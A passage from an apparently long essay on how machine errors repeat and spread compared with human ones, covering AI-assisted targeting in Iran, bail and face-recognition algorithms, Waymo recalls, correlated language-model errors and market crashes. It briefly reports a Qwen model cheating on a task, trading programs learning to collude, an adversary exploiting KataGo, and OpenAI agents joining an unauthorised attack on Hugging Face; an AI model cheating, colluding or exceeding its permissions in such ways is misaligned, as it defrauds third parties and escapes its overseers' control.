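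Nobody has established how many people died. Iran's ambassador said 150 students had died, according to Reuters (2026), while other Iranian officials gave a toll of at least 175, most of them children. The Associated Press reported Iranian state media's figure as 168 people, and CNN reported it as 168 children and 14 adults. The Los Angeles Times estimated that about 120 children had died, and the UN mission counted 157 deaths.

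### The dispute over AI's role

The American military used AI heavily to choose targets in Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the military relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify the most important targets. Maven included Anthropic's model Claude and reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Many people therefore suspected AI when they heard about the school.

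Sources told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), Albergotti explains that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. The base at Minab was a fixed site and had probably been for years on a list compiled by people who studied satellite photographs. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because even an internet search could have revealed the school. Officials who spoke to the New York Times also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

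Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

These accounts can all be true. A person can wrongly list a building in a database, a program that ranks the entries can recommend it years later, and another person can then approve it. The public evidence does not show that AI introduced the error. People had been missing it since 2019, so it is also unclear whether a slower process would have caught it.

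The case supports the narrower claim that a fast targeting process can carry an old error forward. Suppose that 1 per cent of target records are wrong and that checking one properly takes half an hour. A list of 100 targets would contain about one wrong record, and two checkers on duty around the clock could nearly finish it in a day. A list of 1,000 would contain about ten wrong records and need 21 checkers on duty to finish in the same time. If the number of checkers stays the same, most of the longer list goes unchecked, even though the error rate is the same. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised this concern in Washington in September.

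Emotion had little chance to help. Pity might stop an officer from bombing a school, but only if he knows it is a school. The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 could have felt uneasy about it for years without affecting a strike planned from another database.

### The drone at Zaporizhzhia

At Minab, people still approved the target. A program may have chosen the target when a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. On 24 August, the New York Times reported the attack, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

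Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and several others believe they can prove that Russia lets AI pick the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found a small Nvidia computer with object-recognition software that was unencrypted and still readable. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reasons to publicise such a finding, but it rests on physical evidence that other experts could check.

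The deaths do not show that the software misidentified anything. The drone was apparently heading for the petrol station when it hit a wall. A human pilot could also have crashed, or could have attacked the station on purpose. If the designers had told the drone to look for petrol stations, it was following its instructions, which may not have mentioned people nearby. A person watching through a camera could have seen those people and turned away, though a Russian pilot might not have.

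### Bad orders and old maps without machines

People carry out faulty instructions too. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Everyone involved could feel fear and pity, but nobody corrected the error at any stage, much as at Minab. Soldiers at My Lai and policemen at Józefów obeyed orders that were far more obviously wrong.

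Engineers can also test written rules before anyone relies on them, which is an advantage over people, because nobody can put an officer through the same battle repeatedly to find out when he will panic. The SEC thought that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter, and that a second check of the servers in 2012 could have prevented the episode. After Dhahran, the Army ran an endurance test on Patriot to look for other problems with long running times.

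If a program handles 3,000 independent test cases without an error, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000, but only for the kinds of cases tested. Engineers could have run Patriot for eight hours at a time, 3,000 times, without seeing it fail, because its targets fell outside the range gate only after about 20 hours of continuous running. To find the fault, they would have had to question the assumption about running time that caused it.

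Organisations can also learn too narrowly from the errors they find. In October 2011 a trading desk at Knight mistakenly used test data in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders, and ten months later one of them did.

Software may help catch outdated target data as well as spread it. Some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to review. Central Command has already tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. But Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven's earlier introduction made targeting more accurate.

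The alerts that Cohen's sources described left commanders free to continue. A stricter system could block any target whose record was more than two years old until someone had looked at a recent image. This would have delayed some legitimate strikes on the first day of the war, but it would probably have kept the school at Minab off the target list.

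## Errors that repeat instead of varying

Software usually treats like cases alike, so it tends to repeat its errors. Language models are a partial exception, since Qwen cheated in some runs of a task and not in others. A person's errors depend partly on mood, so they vary more from day to day. Outdated information can make people repeat errors too. Anyone who planned a strike from the outdated record at Minab would have picked out the same school, whatever the day and whoever was in command.

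Statisticians separate the repeated part of an error from the varying part with a standard formula:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error, and variance measures how widely the errors scatter around that average. Suppose the staff of a second-hand bookshop guess what each book will sell for. Their guesses are $2 too high on average, and the standard deviation of their errors (the square root of the variance) is $10. A pricing program's guesses are always $5 too high.

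| | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error, one book | Mean squared error, average of 100 books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 | 100 | 104 | 5 |
| Program | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The program prices a single book much more accurately. But when the shop averages *n* independent guesses, the variance shrinks to 100/*n* while the bias stays the same. The staff are more accurate from the fifth book onwards. For a stock of 100 books, they would typically misjudge the total by about $224, and the program by $500.

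A real pricing program is rarely wrong by the same amount on everything. If it overprices novels and underprices atlases, the errors may offset each other in a shop that stocks both, but not in one that stocks mostly novels.

Averages matter only where errors can offset each other. The shop can recover on one book what it lost on another, but a wrongful release does not cancel a wrongful arrest. For arrests, bail and sentences, the single-case figure is the relevant one, and the program does better on it, 25 to 104.

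However, the single-case figure does not show who suffers the errors. If two officials each wrongly refuse one valid application in ten, independently of each other, a valid applicant has a 1 in 100 chance of being refused by both. A program that wrongly refuses him will refuse him every time he applies.

### Judges after a football defeat

In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Eren and Mocan (2018) used Louisiana State University's football results to test whether judges' moods affected juvenile court sentences in Louisiana between 1996 and 2012. When the team lost a game it was expected to win, judges gave longer sentences the following week. Unexpected wins had no effect, and neither did losses in games that were expected to be close.

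The effect was larger among judges who had earned their degrees at that university, which makes coincidence less likely. The sample was also fairly large, at 8,200 sentences by 207 judges, according to Above the Law. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Improbable Research (2022), estimated that each upset defeat led to a total of more than 1,332 extra days of custody and probation.

This is good evidence that mood affects official decisions, but it is not a clear example of variance. The extra punishment fell on Black defendants, so the mood seems to have brought out a bias. One game also upset many judges in the same week, so their errors would not have averaged out across courtrooms.

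A better-known study offers much weaker evidence. Danziger and colleagues (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards and found that prisoners won about 65 per cent of cases at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last. Danziger's group replied that the pattern remained after they allowed for this. Glöckner (2016) then showed by simulation that some of the drop could arise if judges avoid starting long cases just before a break, since favourable rulings take longer. Hunger may still affect rulings, but probably not enough to explain the whole drop.

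### Predicting who will return to court

If judges vary for reasons unrelated to the case, a consistent program should do better. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) tested this on bail hearings in New York City, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. The law there requires judges to consider only whether the defendant will return to court.

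Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The researchers got round this by comparing lenient and strict judges, who saw similar defendants because cases went to whoever was on duty. Records showed how the defendants released by lenient judges later behaved. From this group, an algorithm chose more people to jail until the jailing rate matched that of the strict judges. The researchers could then compare its results with theirs.

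In a simulation of the whole city, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by about 25 per cent without jailing more people than the judges did, or jailed about 42 per cent fewer people without more missed dates. Judges had released about half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a program to predict what judges would do instead of what defendants would do. This program followed the judges' usual practice but left out their departures from it, and it outperformed the judges. They concluded that judges were responding to "noise" as if it were signal. Some of this noise could come from the judge's mood or from a defendant's manner in court, which a judge may take seriously even if it predicts nothing.

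These gains come from a simulation. Judges often receive risk scores and frequently override them, so a court that adopted the algorithm would probably gain less. The algorithm would also repeat its mistakes. A defendant whom it wrongly rates as dangerous would get the same rating in every courtroom in the city, whereas today he might be assigned a judge who would release him.

### One threshold for every face

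In face-recognition software, a repeated error can fall on particular groups. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. NIST, the US standards institute, tests this software for developers around the world. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a system normally uses one fixed threshold for everybody because it cannot adjust to the person in the photograph.

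For one algorithm in its tests, the threshold produced these rates of false matches between photographs of two different people from the same group:

| Group | False matches |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | About 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | About 1 in 72 |

The highest false match rate for any group is more than 200 times the lowest. The photographs were good frontal portraits, so poor cameras cannot explain the gap. NIST attributes it to training data with too little variety and to training that did not aim to equalise false match rates across groups.

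Even a low false match rate can produce many false alarms when police search a large database, because each search makes many comparisons. In an example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software falsely matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in ten million. If police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database, they will get about 200 false alarms for the women and eight for the men.

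This kind of error affected customers of the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Regulators found higher false-positive rates in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities. They banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

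Having people compare the faces instead would probably make matters worse on average. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST researcher Grother (2026) rates software as far better than people at comparing photographs of strangers, especially when the people are tired, hurried or looking at a group they don't know well. Human error therefore also varies between groups.

The gaps also depend on the product, and some developers have narrowed them since 2019. A buyer can set the threshold to suit the group with the most false matches, but the system will then miss more true matches.

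### Two districts with equal crime

A fixed error can also shape the data that a system later learns from. Some police forces send patrols where software predicts crime will happen. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, and each of one force's 100 patrols discovers one crime a year wherever it goes. Last year the force happened to send 60 patrols to A and 40 to B, so it recorded 60 crimes in A and 40 in B.

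If the software divides patrols in proportion to recorded crime, A will get 60 patrols again and they will find 60 crimes. The records will show the same false difference every year, and each year's figures will seem to confirm the forecast.

If the software instead sends every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime, the error grows. After one year A will have 160 recorded crimes and B will still have 40, so A's share will be 80 per cent. After three years it will be 90 per cent.

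Ensign and colleagues (2018) analysed such loops and proposed correcting for where the police had looked. In the example, dividing each district's crimes by its patrols gives one crime per patrol in both districts. Using crimes that victims report, instead of those that patrols discover, also weakens the loop, though victims in some districts report less than those in others.

Officers without software also go where they expect trouble, so they can create the same loop. But an officer who wanders into B out of boredom will find crimes that never enter the data of a program that sends no one there.

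The evidence is less clear on how often this happens in practice. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) ran a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which either a program or human analysts chose where officers patrolled. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Two of the researchers had helped found the company that sold such software, and the program worked mainly from reported burglaries and car thefts, which depend less on where patrols go. The trial suggests the program was no more biased than the analysts, but both could have been biased in the same way.

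### Errors that an opponent can reuse

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but an enemy, a thief or a rival trader will look for errors they can cause deliberately. An error that repeats is much more useful to them than one that comes and goes.

Suppose a forged pass has a one in ten chance of fooling any given guard, and one forgery in ten fools the scanner at the gate. A forger's first attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success either way. But a pass that fools the scanner once will fool it every time, while the chance of a pass fooling five different guards is one in 100,000. A forger who can buy the same scanner can also test his passes at home and bring only one that works.

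The Go program KataGo played better than any human but had a weakness of this kind. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97 per cent of games. The opponent let KataGo surround a small group of stones and then surrounded KataGo's own ring of stones, a danger KataGo did not recognise. The opponent otherwise played so poorly that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. A person who had lost this way once would probably have been wary in the next game.

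People try to deceive face-recognition systems too. Grother lists spoofing, in which someone imitates another person's face, and evasion, in which someone tries not to match their own earlier photograph. Two people can also blend their portraits into one passport picture that resembles them both.

A guard's changing moods offer some protection, because a forger cannot test in advance how the guard will judge his pass tomorrow. This works only if the forger faces consequences for failing. If he can walk away from each refusal and try again, he will get past a guard after about ten attempts on average, whereas a scanner that rejects his pass once would keep rejecting it.

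An agent can also be unpredictable without having moods. Since 2007, police at Los Angeles airport have used a program that chooses checkpoint locations at random, giving more weight to places where an attack would do the most harm. People who try to act randomly tend to fall into patterns, so a program designed to choose randomly can be harder to predict than a guard.

### Waymo and the school buses

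Defenders of machines reply that a repeated error is easier to find, and that engineers can correct it everywhere at once. It is easier to find because it shows up the first time somebody tests the case that triggers it. If a driver makes a mistake one time in 20, an examiner needs 59 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, provides a test of both claims. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove on too early.

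Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The software was already designed to keep cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus and moved the car on.

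The fault was fairly easy to find. The first known case occurred on 22 September. In October NHTSA opened an investigation after a single reported incident, reasoning that earlier incidents were very likely because the cars drove about two million miles a week. An incident involving one careless human driver would not have supported the same inference about other drivers. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case, they had corrected the software in all 3,067 cars. By then police had issued 12 citations, and no car had hit anyone.

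No driving course could reach 3,067 people so quickly, but a software release had also spread the fault to the whole fleet.

The violations continued after the correction. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 by January 2026, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board describes one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

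The software fix could not have prevented this error, because a person made it. Errors that looked to bystanders like one repeated fault had at least two causes. Five other vehicles also passed the same stopped bus, which suggests that ordinary drivers are a poor standard here. Waymo had said after its fix that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, and it declined a request to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

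Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny (2026), which adds that the total number of incidents is confidential.

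The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because NHTSA's data covered almost a year of driving after the fix and only about two months before. If 40 per cent of the incidents fell in the two months before the fix and 60 per cent in the 12 months after, the monthly number would have dropped by three quarters. But incidents still occurred after the fix, so the claim that engineers can correct a fault everywhere at once is only partly true here.

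Waymo can also restrict its cars before it knows how to fix them. According to NHTSA, Waymo found in 2026 that its cars might drive into floodwater on faster roads, and by 20 April it had tightened their weather limits and updated their maps across the fleet while it was still developing a permanent remedy. It also restricted freeway driving after finding that cars could enter closed construction zones.

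### Waymo's crash rates

The school-bus fault has to be weighed against the rest of the cars' driving. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
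| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

That is about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The figures come from the company, but they are based on crash reports it must file with the regulator, and other researchers can download the data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and used human figures matched by vehicle type, road type and location.

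Police never hear of many minor injuries, so Waymo raises the human figure by an estimate that may not be accurate for every city. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways. Neither problem looks large enough to explain a gap of 82 per cent.

No one knows how much of the gap comes from the absence of emotion. The cars do not get angry or impatient, but they also do not drink, fall asleep or look at their phones, and they have sensors on every side.

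A low crash rate also doesn't rule out a fault in one kind of situation. Nearly all the school-bus violations would be missing from these figures because they caused no crash. If a car had killed a child, the total would have risen by one and still looked excellent.

### Faults that nobody found for years

Waymo's fault came to light quickly because school buses carry cameras and the law on what drivers must do is clear. Other repeated errors have lasted much longer. Britain's Post Office began installing its faulty accounting system, Horizon, in 1999, but a court did not rule until December 2019 that its bugs could create false shortfalls in branch accounts. The errors recurred in branches across the country, yet many managers later said that when they rang the helpline, they were told nobody else had the problem. Because nobody with the power to act compared their cases, each shortfall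 looked like theft by one person.

Some errors also prevent the evidence against them from appearing, as when a program stops sending patrols to district B. A bail algorithm that wrongly jails a certain type of defendant will never be contradicted, because a person in jail cannot show that he would have come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues tested their algorithm on the decisions of lenient judges in New York, which would not have existed if one program had decided every case there.

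## Errors shared by many copies

Horizon's false shortfalls appeared one branch at a time over many years. Other faults affect many copies of a system on the same day because the copies all encounter the same trigger. The harm can then be much greater than people would expect from the error rate, since few or no working copies are left to take over.

*Monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on one system, or on very similar systems. The term comes from farming, where a farmer who plants one variety in every field gets good harvests until a disease arrives that the variety cannot resist. People can also fail together, most obviously in a panic, so a fair comparison is between a monoculture and a group of people who sometimes panic together.

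### What averaging can still do

Averaging helped the bookshop staff because their errors were independent. Suppose that each of *N* agents makes errors with variance *s*², and that *r* is the correlation between any two agents' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average is made up of *N* terms of *s*², one for each agent, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair, all divided by *N*². This simplifies to

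variance of the average = *s*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*

If *r* is 0, the variance shrinks to *s*²/*N*, as it did in the bookshop. If *r* is 1, it stays at *s*² and averaging achieves nothing. The *effective number of independent agents* is how many truly independent agents would give the same benefit:

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation of errors | Ten agents are worth | A thousand agents are worth |
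|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

If the agents' errors have a correlation of *r*, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/*r* independent agents. Even at a correlation of 0.2, which is plausible for people, a thousand agents are equivalent to only about five independent ones.

### One bad day in 200

Suppose a thousand people each make an error on 2 per cent of days, independently of one another. Together they make about 20 errors a day, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a day with 100 errors would practically never happen. If a thousand copies of a program replace them, and the copies share one fault that is triggered on 0.5 per cent of days, the average falls to five errors a day, but all thousand copies fail together on one day in 200.

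Over 200 days the people make about 4,000 errors and the copies about 1,000. If each error does the same harm whenever it happens, the copies do a quarter as much harm. But if the errors are breakdowns and the repair crews can handle 50 a day, the people will almost never overwhelm the crews, while the copies will leave 950 breakdowns unrepaired on the one day they all fail.

This example assumes that the people never influence each other, which understates their risk of failing together. Suppose instead that on one day in 1,000 a rumour frightens them and 600 make the same mistake. Their average rises only from 20 errors a day to 20.6, and the correlation between any two people's errors is still below 0.02. A researcher who measured that correlation would probably call their errors independent, and would badly underestimate how many they make on their worst day. A low measured correlation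 therefore doesn't rule out a mass failure among people or machines.

People can also make the same error at the same time. On 28 and 29 October 1929, long before computers traded shares, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly a quarter as investors panicked. Researchers have measured how strongly language models' errors correlate, but nobody seems to have done the same for people in a panic, so it is not known which correlation is generally higher. Panic takes time to pass from person to person and leaves some people unaffected, but it can reach people with quite different jobs and training, whereas a software fault directly affects only the machines that run the software.

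### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across copies of a single model. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, bet in a simulated market on questions with one right and one wrong answer. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2 per cent. Raising the number of copies from five to 40 made no difference.

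Part of the correlation comes from a common stage of training, in which developers train a model to prefer the better of two answers. In a 70-billion-parameter version of the model Tulu 3, this stage raised accuracy from 68 to 78 per cent, but it also raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, which made extra copies less useful. Soligo and colleagues used training of this kind to make Gemma calmer. It is an open question whether calming a model also makes its copies' errors more alike.

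These figures may be too high for other tasks, because the questions were about popular misconceptions, which appear in every model's training text.

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

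That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro scored each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then subtracted this from the forecast. When something surprising happens, everyone who sensibly thought it unlikely has a large error in the same direction, so some of the 0.77 reflects how unpredictable the events were. The human figure also comes from earlier research that may have measured errors differently.

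Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models choose the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In one data set, of 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company. They also tended to be more similar between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A buyer who chooses the two most accurate models may therefore get more similar errors than one who chooses two mediocre models.

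However, 33 per cent is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. For example, most people who do not know the capital of Australia say Sydney without copying each other.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) pursued this objection. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers. Suppose two models are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4 per cent of questions. But if both models always get the easier half of the questions right, and each gets 60 per cent of the harder half right, both will be wrong on 8 per cent of all questions, even though neither model's answers influence the other's.

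When Jo and colleagues adjusted for how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong answer was, much of the correlation in Kim and colleagues' data disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. This does not prove that the models are independent, because the only evidence of a question's difficulty is how many models get it wrong, so a blind spot shared by all the models would just make the question look hard. OpenAI's models appeared almost unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but correlation appeared when they added models from other companies. In a second, more varied set of models, they found similarities that difficulty could not explain, and these seemed to depend on who had built each model.

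The unadjusted figure is still the relevant one for deciding how far to rely on many models, because the difficulty of the cases doesn't reduce the harm when every model fails at once. The adjustment matters more for choosing a remedy, since a second company's model can help with errors peculiar to the first, but not with cases that are hard for every model.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, ranking applicants at random would leave only about 0.3 per cent of them without an interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent had none. Random ranking is again a low standard, because most firms ought to turn down an unsuitable applicant, and human recruiters share tastes too. The worrying cases are good applicants whom every model ranks too low, because applying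 elsewhere helps them little.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Markets provide better evidence of what happens when many systems act alike, because one trader's sales change the prices that others face.

In the second week of August 2007, some of the world's most successful hedge funds suffered record losses. Nearly all were quantitative funds, which choose shares with computer models. Newspapers reported that some had lost between 5 and 30 per cent since the start of the month. These funds bought shares that their models rated highly and sold borrowed shares that the models rated poorly, which was supposed to protect them whether the market rose or fell.

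Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that the losses began when someone quickly closed a large quantitative long-short portfolio, probably to raise cash after losing money on mortgages. Closing it meant selling the shares it held and buying back those it had sold short, which moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Some of those funds then cut their own positions, which moved prices further and caused more losses.

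Borrowing made this worse. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and borrows to hold positions worth $800 million. If prices move against it by 2 per cent, it loses $16 million and has $84 million left. To get back to a ratio of eight to one, it has to cut its positions by 16 per cent, to $672 million. Every similar fund has to make the same cut in the same shares.

On Friday 10 August, prices recovered much of their losses, and funds that had already cut their positions missed part of the recovery. In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to time the events. They found signs of a 45-minute sell-off on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. From 8 August, traders who normally buy when others are selling seem to have pulled back. Both papers rely on simulated portfolios because hedge funds do not disclose their positions. Khandani and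 Lo stress that their explanation is tentative.

Khandani and Lo do not think the models' methods had failed. They imagine funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and sell every share with an even one. If enough funds adopted this pointless strategy, one large fund's exit would still hurt all the others. The harm would come from the funds holding the same shares, which people can also do without computers. They compare the episode with the stock market crash of 1987 and the collapse of Dutch tulip prices in 1637.

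Fear did contribute. Khandani and Lo mention a climate of panic over mortgages, which made managers and investors less willing to bear risk. But many funds also had rules that required them to sell after a loss, and such rules have much the same effect as a manager's fear, but more reliably. Lenders can also demand their money back whether or not a fund's manager is afraid. Removing fear would therefore have helped only the funds that were free to keep their positions.

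### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, quoted at length in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, traces the crash to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set its algorithm to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the company had used human traders as well as algorithms that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

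The rule treated heavy trading as a sign of plentiful buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. If this reselling raised the volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, the algorithm's sales target would rise from 1,800 to 5,400, even with no new buyers. CNNMoney (2010) reports that the algorithm did respond to rising volume by selling more. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

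The Dow fell nearly 1,000 points, which briefly wiped out about $1 trillion.

Kirilenko and colleagues analysed every trade in these contracts on that day and the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders did not significantly change their trading pattern as prices fell. This steadiness under pressure, which people hope to get from machines, did not stop the crash. The high-frequency traders usually held no more than about 4,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb an order to sell 75,000. Just before the worst moment, they sold about 2,000 that they had bought earlier, as they normally would have, and prices fell further.

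Two kinds of automatic pause then had opposite effects. At 2:45 p.m., the exchange's computer stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter and change their orders. The company was praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim.

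In individual shares, pausing made the flash crash worse. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) explains that market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had systems designed to pause when prices moved too far. Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many paused together, hardly anyone was left to buy. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and some shares sold for a penny. This could happen without anyone panicking, although the market had been nervous all day about European government debt.

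### Traders that learn not to compete

Programs can also come to act alike without any shock. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which trading programs with private information learned by trial and error. The programs earned higher profits than competition would have allowed, at other investors' expense, although they could not communicate and had not been instructed to cooperate.

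Dou and colleagues found two ways this happens. In the first, each program keeps its orders small so that the price does not reveal the program's information. If the price shows that one of them has traded more aggressively, the others do the same for a while, which makes the aggression unprofitable. The programs learn this punishment from experience.

In the second, the programs share a mistake. Suppose a large order gains $30 or loses $10 with equal probability, while a small order always gains $6. The large order earns more on average, at $10. But a program that stops placing large orders after its first loss has less than one chance in 1,000 of still placing them after ten attempts, and once it stops, it gets no further results that could correct the mistake. If every program learns this way, nearly all of them will settle on small orders. Knowledge at Wharton describes this as a learning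 bias shared by the algorithms. The shared error raises profits here, because each program earns more when all of them place small orders.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and these programs made none. This is a fair objection to the word, and it may matter in court because competition law mostly prohibits agreements, but other investors would lose money whether or not the programs had an agreement. A stronger reason for caution is that the result comes from simulations with fairly simple learning programs and does not show that real trading systems behave this way.

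In his speech *Artificial Intelligence*, Barr (2025), then the US Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, warned that widespread use of generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk. He added that agents told to maximise profit might converge on strategies that amount to coordinated market manipulation. He did not say how likely these outcomes were. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on the same few models might take similar positions and react in the same way under stress. This happened with much older technology in August 2007. Hansen and Lee's simulated markets suggest that it can also happen with language models, since an early wrong signal occasionally misled a whole series of them.

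### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and said afterwards that they had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But a car could also send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that some waited a long time for an answer. Cars stood in the road with their hazard lights flashing, and Waymo suspended the service.

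Supervision failed here because all the cars needed it at the same time. Suppose 20 assistants can each answer 60 questions an hour, or 1,200 in total. If 800 cars each send one question an hour, as they normally do, the assistants have time to spare. If a power cut makes every car send six questions an hour, 4,800 will arrive each hour and the backlog will grow by 3,600 an hour. Neither hiring enough assistants for an average day nor making each one more alert helps with this.

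Stopping is usually safe for one unsure car, but dozens of stopped cars can block a street that fire engines need. Human drivers also handle dark traffic lights badly, and some ignore the rule and drive straight through. But they do not all have to wait for the same small group of people. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

Copies of a system do not always act alike. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined a single unauthorised attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

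### Using different systems

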